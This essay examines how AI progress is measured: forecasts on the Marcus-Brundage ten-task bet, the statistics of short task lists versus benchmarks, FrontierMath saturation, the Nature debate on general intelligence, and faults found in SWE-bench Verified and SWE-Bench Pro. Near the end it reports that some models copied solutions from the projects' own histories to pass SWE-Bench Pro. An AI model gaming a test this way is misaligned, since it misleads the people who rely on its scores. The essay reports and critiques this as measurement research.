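Barnett put the five tasks from Marcus's letter to Musk on Metaculus in 2022, soon after making his bet. By June, according to Astral Codex Ten, forecasters thought Musk would probably win if he accepted the bet. They were far less hopeful about the cooking task than about the others. The Metaculus question *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* stood at 26% in July 2025, with 302 forecasters, and traders on Manifold's version put the chance at 24% in September. A robot passes if it cooks at least 20 non-trivial dishes across at least three kitchens it hasn't seen, and fails no more than 1% of the time.

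The difficulty of formalising proofs as a test depends heavily on the terms. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* accepts an AI that can formalise 75% of the mathematics papers posted to a large preprint server that year. A system with exactly that success rate would have about a 0.3% chance of formalising 20 papers out of 20, as the Marcus-Brundage bet requires.

| Forecast | Site | Date | Chance |
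|---|---|---|---|
| AI does at least three of the five 2022 tasks before 2030 | Metaculus | January 2025 | 96% |
| Novel task before 2030 | Metaculus | January 2025 | 99% |
| Proof task before 2030 | Metaculus | January 2025 | 90% |
| Proof task, with a 75% success rate | Manifold | September 2024 | 70% |
| Cook task before 2030 | Metaculus | July 2025 | 26% |
| Marcus beats Brundage | Metaculus | January 2025 | 83% |
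| Marcus beats Brundage | Metaculus | November 2025 | 85.5% |

All these figures predate the mathematical results of 2026, so forecasters today may well give Brundage better odds. Some of the figures were also inconsistent. In September 2025 Manifold listed a 68% chance that at least half of Marcus's predictions about 2029 would prove accurate. If those are the five predictions in his letter, this conflicts with the 96% on Metaculus, since Marcus can't be right about half of them if AI does three. Manifold also put *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* at 52% in July 2025, twice the figure for the cook, although a general household robot sounds at least as hard to build.

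Metaculus also has two questions about general AI, each of which is a short list of tasks that a single system must complete in full. The easier list includes a Turing test, Winograd schemas, the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam) and the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. The harder list includes a two-hour Turing test, MMLU, APPS and the assembly of a model car from instructions.

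In October 2022 forecasters' median date was 2028 for the easier list and 2040 for the harder one. By late December 2025 the estimate for general AI had moved earlier, to May 2033, according to Manifold's *What will happen in 2026* (2025). In July 2026 Metaculus' own list of questions showed August 2028 for the easier list and October 2032 for the harder one. The date for the easier list had hardly moved in almost four years, even though language models had become very good at that list's exam questions. This is probably because one system still has to pass every part, and somebody has to organise a formal Turing test and certify the result.

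### Do exam-like tasks fall before real-world ones?

The two lists with the most detailed results, Barnett and Besiroglu's and Cotra's, seem to suggest that AI passes exams before it can do practical jobs. Five of their items resemble exams: MMLU, MATH, APPS and the two olympiad tasks. AI has clearly done MATH and the olympiad tasks, while the status of MMLU and APPS is unclear, mainly because of problems with the benchmarks. AI has not clearly done any of the four practical jobs: the dishes, the driving, the party and the wedding.

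That is weak evidence for a general rule. If three successes were distributed at random among nine items, all three would be exam-like about 12% of the time. The three successes are also all in competition mathematics, so they may show only that AI became very good at that. Adding the five picture prompts from Scott Alexander's bet with Vitor wouldn't help, because they are neither exam questions nor practical jobs.

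Publicity could also explain some of the pattern. A company can run its model on an exam in an afternoon and announce the score, but to show that the model can plan a wedding, the company has to find a couple willing to take the risk.

In a December 2024 survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Cotra, by contrast, overestimated 2025 progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where OpenAI claimed a jump from about 2% to about 24% a week after she answered. About half the survey questions concerned benchmarks, and the rest concerned real-world effects.

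Cotra's error on revenue was much larger and in the opposite direction. She expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to grow from about $4.5 billion to about $17 billion, but the survey's organisers put the result at $30.5 billion. She suspects that their starting figure was too low and that $6.4 billion would have been closer. Applying her growth rate to that figure gives about $24 billion, which is still a fifth too low.

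AI systems can bring in revenue long before they can do a whole job alone, because customers may still find them useful. A programmer might pay for a coding tool that needs constant correction, but an AI wedding planner that forgets to book the caterer is worse than none. So AI could have large effects on the economy while it still fails most of the practical tasks on a list. The pattern, if it is real, applies to doing practical jobs completely and reliably, and doesn't extend to everything other than exams.

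### Are tasks that are easy to specify easier for AI?

Cotra suggests a different explanation for the early successes. She chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and she thinks this also made them disproportionately easy for AI. This is plausible because a computer can often check a precisely specified result, which makes it easier for AI to practice.

The olympiad fits this explanation, but several other items don't. A win rate at Slay the Spire 2 is easy to measure, and AI was far below the required one in August. The pass criteria for the dishwashing robot and the Tesla are very exact, and both milestones are still in doubt. Meanwhile, AI has probably met a very vague criterion by making a visual novel as good as "the trashiest" ones on Steam.

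How easily a system can practise probably matters more than how precisely someone can word the task. When a robot drops a plate, someone has to replace it, and Tesla can't let its cars crash to learn which manoeuvres are dangerous. This explanation fits Slay the Spire 2 less well, because a computer can run a card game quickly and with little computing power. But Cotra ruled out training the system specifically on the game, so it couldn't use that advantage.

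Short lists also don't test her suggestion well, because people leave out the tasks they can't specify. Cotra came close to including one. She gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. The condition is reasonably clear, but testing it directly would require a company to fire all those people, which no company is going to do.

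## How does a short list compare with a formal benchmark?

By Gary Marcus's count, AI had done perhaps none of the ten tasks at the end of 2025 and "approximately zero" in September 2026. By contrast, scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose sharply. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of them in autumn 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and less than a year later OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98%. Solving mathematics problems and writing screenplays take different abilities, but part of the contrast comes from how the two kinds of test turn attempts into a score.

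### Ten items or 500

Suppose a tester picks n tasks at random from a large collection, and a system can do a share p of the collection. The system's score will vary with the selection, with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). If p is 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with 10 tasks and about 2 with 500. Two systems that can each do 50% of the collection, each tested on its own ten random tasks, would differ by 20 points or more about half the time.

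This formula matters when somebody cites the result of the Marcus-Brundage bet as evidence of an AI's generality, because the ten tasks then represent all other tasks. The judges don't need it, because the bet concerns only those ten. An AI would probably pass or fail some of the tasks together, such as the film and the novel, or the book and the screenplay. If the list consisted of five such pairs, the standard error would rise to 22 points. Benchmarks have this problem too. All 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, come from 12 open-source projects, so they carry less information than 500 unrelated problems would.

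Repeating trials and adding problems reduce different kinds of error. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on the 48 problems then in Tier 4, with a different harness each time. The model solved six problems in each run and eight in total, so it solved only four both times. More runs would have given a better estimate of how reliably it solved these 48 problems, but Epoch would have needed more problems to better estimate how well it would do on others.

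### How a list can hide progress

Each item on a benchmark is usually marked right or wrong, so partial progress shows up only in the average score. A short list can hide even that progress if each task has its own high threshold. Suppose a list has ten tasks, a task counts as done at a 95% success rate, and a system has the same success rate on all ten. The score stays at 0 out of 10 as that rate climbs from 40% to 90%, but at 96% it is 10 out of 10. Anyone following only the list would see no progress and then a sudden leap, even if the system had improved steadily.

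This assumes that the judges know the true success rates. In practice they would have to estimate them, and the last column below shows what would happen if they ran each task 100 times and required at least 95 successes.

| True success rate on every task | Tasks done, if judges know the rate | Average number of tasks passed, with 100 trials each |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.6 |
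| 94% | 0 | 4.4 |
| 96% | 10 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 10 | 10 |

Even with 100 trials per task, the outcome would depend partly on luck. A system with a true success rate of 96% on all ten tasks, which is above the bar, would pass eight or more only about 64% of the time. And 100 trials is far more than anyone will run for tasks involving novels.

Real tasks also differ in difficulty, which would spread the leap over months or years. The bettors could avoid most of the problem by publishing a success rate for each task alongside the verdict. That would take little extra work for legal briefs, since the judges need several anyway.

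### The six problems of the 2025 olympiad

A short test can also be uninformative because its items have the wrong difficulties. In July 2025, experimental systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that these results revealed little about how far AI had advanced.

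The argument uses difficulty ratings by the coach of the American team. The five problems that the systems solved were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from an American contest, and its AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the previous year's olympiad. So the five successes showed no new level of ability, and the failure on the sixth problem ruled out only an extraordinary jump in ability. A problem rated 35 or 40 would have been a far more useful test, but that year's contest didn't have one.

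Epoch credits the systems with reliability. They had one submission per problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap, in a format that no program could check automatically. A count of solved problems alone doesn't convey that achievement.

The ten tasks have a similar gap in difficulty between the three that require prize-calibre work and the other seven. A system that scores seven could be barely able to write a good brief or nearly able to write a great novel, and its score would be the same either way.

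### Comparable scores, trends and no panel

The gap would matter less if the list had hundreds of tasks at every level, as a benchmark can. Benchmarks also test different systems on the same items. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on its benchmark index at about 40% of the cost per task. No such comparison exists for the ten tasks.

Benchmark scores are only partly comparable, because they also depend on the harness. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose significantly, and it had to test the main models again. Developers also haven't always used the same questions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Epoch uses 484 of the 500 problems, while the developers of GPT-5 used 477 and those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 489. Readers can still check such differences much more easily than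 they can compare two panels' opinions of two novels.

Because the scores move gradually, people can also forecast them. The December 2024 survey that Ajeya Cotra answered had 421 respondents, many of them early in careers in AI, who predicted the best scores on five benchmarks a year later. Epoch AI compares the median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
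|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the forecasts were almost exact, and only the one for Cybench was badly wrong. Like Cotra, the median respondent did much worse on revenue, expecting about half of what the leading AI companies earned. Good forecasts of benchmark scores therefore don't guarantee good forecasts of what AI will change.

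A list and a benchmark cost money at different stages. Marcus and Brundage could write ten tasks for nothing, but judging one system on them properly could be very expensive. With SWE-bench Verified, most of the human work came first. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems before it chose 500. After that, testing another model needed only computing time, because each project's own tests checked the answers. The result didn't depend on the judgment of a panel, the model's developer or its critics.

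### How fast a hard benchmark saturates

A benchmark stops being useful when the best systems get nearly everything right. FrontierMath Tier 4 reached that point sooner than forecasters expected. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* thought the best score at the end of the year would most likely be between 60% and 80%, and gave a 4% chance to 90% or more. GPT-6 Astra passed 90% almost four months before the year ended.

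The scores from 2025 and 2026 aren't perfectly comparable, because Epoch corrected errors in the set in June 2026, leaving 43 problems. Astra's 98% on that set is 42 right answers, so even a much better system could beat it by only one problem.

Leaked answers probably don't explain the early scores. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, but Epoch withheld the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 withheld problems and only three of the 28 that OpenAI could see. The numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance, but if OpenAI had trained on the answers, we would expect the opposite result.

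Tier 4 saturated quickly, but it gave some warning because its scores rose for months before AI solved a Millennium problem. During those months, task 9 on the list stayed at "not done". A long list of research problems would have given the same warning if anyone had drawn one up.

### The exchange in Nature

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature, argue that results like these show it does. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Then they look for increasingly demanding evidence, as Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The first tier includes ordinary conversation, and the expert tier includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields. Revolutionary discoveries belong to a superhuman tier,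 which almost no person reaches. In their view, AI has reached the first two tiers.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the comment's argument that "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates". On this view, requiring an AI to do all ten tasks, or even eight, would be unfair, because nobody demands as much of a person before calling them intelligent.

Marcus replied in Nature with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. In a summary reprinted in *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), Capraro argues that Chen and colleagues have redefined general intelligence, from robustness and generalisation to behaviour that matches benchmarks. He says they also confuse high scores with an ability to handle new situations, and ignore that very different processes can produce the same output.

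The longer version of the reply adds evidence for each point. Companies increasingly train models on benchmarks or on artificial data that closely resembles them. In one medical study, models still answered accurately after researchers removed key inputs, which suggests the models weren't using those inputs. Small changes elsewhere, however, made the answers unstable. In another study, models rated the reliability of news sources much as people did, but they used different criteria and gave confident verdicts where people withheld judgement.

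Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is weaker evidence, because it's a forecast and productivity can lag far behind ability. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that factories needed about 40 years to reorganise around electricity. He also thinks the public misreads rising benchmark scores as a sign that AI is about to take everyone's jobs.

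The objection about novelty is good when the test items are public, but it has less force against FrontierMath, whose problems aren't. The objection about different processes applies equally to Marcus's own bet, because the judges will see only a novel or a legal brief, not how it was produced. The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a stronger version of this objection in a comment on the Daily Nous post. He argued that a large enough look-up table could give the right reply to any typed question, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. His example is also an extreme case of contamination. A benchmark that uses old questions can't fully rule out contamination, but the bettors can at least use films and novels created after the system was trained.

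### Do benchmarks measure what they claim?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no dataset can stand for a general ability such as understanding language. They compare benchmarks to the museum in the Sesame Street book that inspired their title, which claims to hold everything in the world and has one room for carrots and another for things on a wall. They think benchmarks are put together in a similar way, because researchers build them from whatever data is easily available, not from a theory of the ability being tested. They cite an earlier complaint that years of competition to classify irises and mushrooms had no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

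In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About a third compared models with a human baseline, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. At least 27% took some of their items from convenient sources. Such items can mislead in ways that are easy to miss. For instance, an exam that forbids calculators uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on it won't predict how the model handles larger numbers.

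The ten tasks would do no better on most of these points. They have no human baseline, and Marcus and Brundage left out robotics partly because Brundage hadn't followed it closely, so convenience shaped their list as much as it shaped the collection in Grover's museum. But several of the tasks are complete pieces of real work, which most benchmarks lack. Bean and colleagues also note that a small set of well-chosen items can be more valid than a large one.

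METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tested whether AI-written code that passes one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, would be accepted in real projects. Four maintainers of projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 pieces of AI-written code without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR adjusted the AI results for how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were. After the adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI code that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. Success rates based on the maintainers' decisions were on average 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark's scores.

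Some rejections were for poor style, but others were for code that broke something else or didn't fix the problem. METR warns against reading the rejections as a limit on what AI can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so current models might do better.

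### What was wrong with SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified also contained faulty problems. Each problem gives a model a real bug report and a copy of the code, and hidden tests check whether the model's fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, usually because the tests rejected correct solutions. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description.

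OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found 82 faulty. That is 16% of the whole benchmark, and the 362 unaudited problems may include more. A score on 500 items has a standard error of only about two percentage points, but adding items doesn't reduce the error that arises when many of them have the same kind of fault.

OpenAI also found contamination. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem, for some of the tasks. Anthropic has since reported a score of 93.9%, which leaves about 30 failures, so the model must have passed more than 50 of the 82 faulty problems. It may have guessed the missing requirements or seen the answers in training, or OpenAI may have been wrong to call the problems nearly impossible.

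OpenAI had a possible motive for retiring this benchmark, since Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. But Epoch AI, which had earlier put the error rate at 5 to 10%, now labels it "Flawed" too. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, as a replacement. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's automated review, with a researcher making the final decisions, had found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

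An outsider's audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's figure of roughly 30% is higher partly because it also counted tasks that were too easy to pass. Its engineers thought the tests for 9.4% of tasks checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models had copied solutions they found in the projects' own histories.

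An automatic marker still relies on the judgement of the people who wrote its tests, and their mistakes may go unnoticed until hundreds of published scores depend on them. A panel's mistakes are easier to spot because people argue about them, as they did over Scott Alexander's robot farmer.

### Designs in between

Several newer tests combine the realism of a list with the size or fixed rules of a benchmark. OpenAI's GDPval, launched in September 2025, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal document or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, and each task takes a person about seven hours on average. Other professionals compare the AI's result with a human's without knowing which is which. OpenAI keeps most of the tasks private to limit contamination, and it admits that this grading is expensive.

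When GDPval launched, graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December. The blind comparison gives GDPval a human baseline, which the bet lacks. But the tasks come with full instructions, so it doesn't test whether a system can work out what a client wants, and the score doesn't show how bad the AI's worst work is.

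The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, is stricter than GDPval. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural plans and video games. Each took about 29 hours on average. Human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Only a month earlier, Opus 4.1 had come close to matching professionals on GDPval. Both tests use paid work, so the difference must come mainly from the Index's longer projects, greater variety of files and stricter standard for acceptance. These launch scores are a year old and are a poor guide to current systems.

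Epoch AI's collection of unsolved mathematics problems, launched in January 2026, is closer to a list. Mathematicians contributed the problems, and Epoch wrote programs to check the answers. Contamination is impossible at first because there are no answers to leak, and even one solution is a discovery. GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first solution in March. The design works only for problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding an object with certain properties, which excludes much of mathematics. It also can't measure small improvements, because a system that nearly solves a problem scores nothing.

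*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and a large group that includes Marcus, has ten items like the bet but scores each by degree, up to ten points. The items are abilities drawn from a long-established theory of human intelligence. The paper defines AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive skills.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
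|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

If an ability counted as done only if it scored nine points or more, GPT-5 would score three out of ten and GPT-4 zero. Such a list would miss GPT-5's gains in reasoning, vision and hearing, which the totals record. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still takes its scores from the same table, although much stronger models have appeared since GPT-5.

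Adding up the points is also a problem, because strength in one ability can make up for the complete absence of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on storing memories. The system gets nine points for speed, though few people would call it generally intelligent if it couldn't remember anything new from one session to the next. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because it scores zero on storing memories.

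Choosing the abilities from an existing theory answers part of the complaint by Raji and colleagues. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that nobody can later quietly narrow the ten abilities to the ones a system is good at. The bet is more lenient, since a system can fail any two of its ten tasks and still win. But the same paper notes that the definition doesn't require a system to transfer its abilities to new conditions. The bet tries to test this transfer with unseen films, new novels and unfamiliar games.
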